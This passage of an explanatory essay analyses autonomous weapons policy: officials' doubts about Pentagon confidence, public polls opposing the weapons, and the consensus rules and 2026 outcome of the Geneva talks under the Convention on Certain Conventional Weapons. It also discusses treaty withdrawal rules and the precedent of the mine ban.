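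"Dozens" is also a count, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many people answered. The 10% threshold groups officials who think disaster is unlikely but possible with those who expect it. Losing control of AI is a different danger from a drone mistaking a farmer for a soldier, so an official worried about the first might still support autonomous weapons.

The finding does show that some people inside the institutions that use these systems have doubts, while their leaders express confidence. Nine days later, Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reported that a senior official had dismissed rising fears about AI. If the Pentagon loosens Directive 3000.09, cautious staff could still demand thorough tests, but they would be relying on habit and would be under pressure from the president's memorandum to move faster.

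### Publics against the weapons and states against a ban

Outside the United States, opinion and policy are further apart. In the Ipsos polls, about six in ten people across more than two dozen countries opposed autonomous weapons, and in Maryland's survey 74% of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty. Most governments agree with them. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against it.

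The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can stop the rest. Suppose each of the 128 members had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objected would be

$$0.99^{128} \approx 0.28$$

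*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states at the November 2026 conference favored a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

Russia delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. On the last day, 21 November, it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The Science Diplomat, a news site, reported that experts have two years to write the text and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

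Observers read the same sentence differently. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called it a setback because any state can later prevent the text from becoming a binding protocol. He quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who called it "an empty agreement". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, took a more moderate view, reporting that the members agreed on something, though not on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. A duty to produce a text is some progress after thirteen years of discussion. But the requirement that blocked a mandate in 2026 will also apply to the finished text, and the decision gives Russia and the United States no new reason to accept it.

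Public opinion has little influence on this process. In the first Ipsos poll, in 2017, 69% of Russians opposed autonomous weapons, the highest share of any public surveyed. Their government has since done as much as any to prevent a ban, with no visible backlash at home. American voters could in principle punish a president who resists a treaty, but few choose a candidate for that reason. Americans also become more supportive of the weapons when a pollster mentions that other countries have them, so a president can oppose a treaty by citing a concern that many of its supporters share.

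If states did adopt a binding protocol, it would be harder to abandon than most American rules. A member must give a year's notice to leave the convention or one of its protocols, and a member at war when the year ends stays bound until the fighting stops. A new president therefore could not drop the rule during a war. A president could, however, decline to join the protocol.

Campaigners can also seek a treaty among willing states, without the others. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came about this way, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the ban because they feared Russia, which was not bound by it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers would likewise leave its members facing rivals still free to build those weapons.
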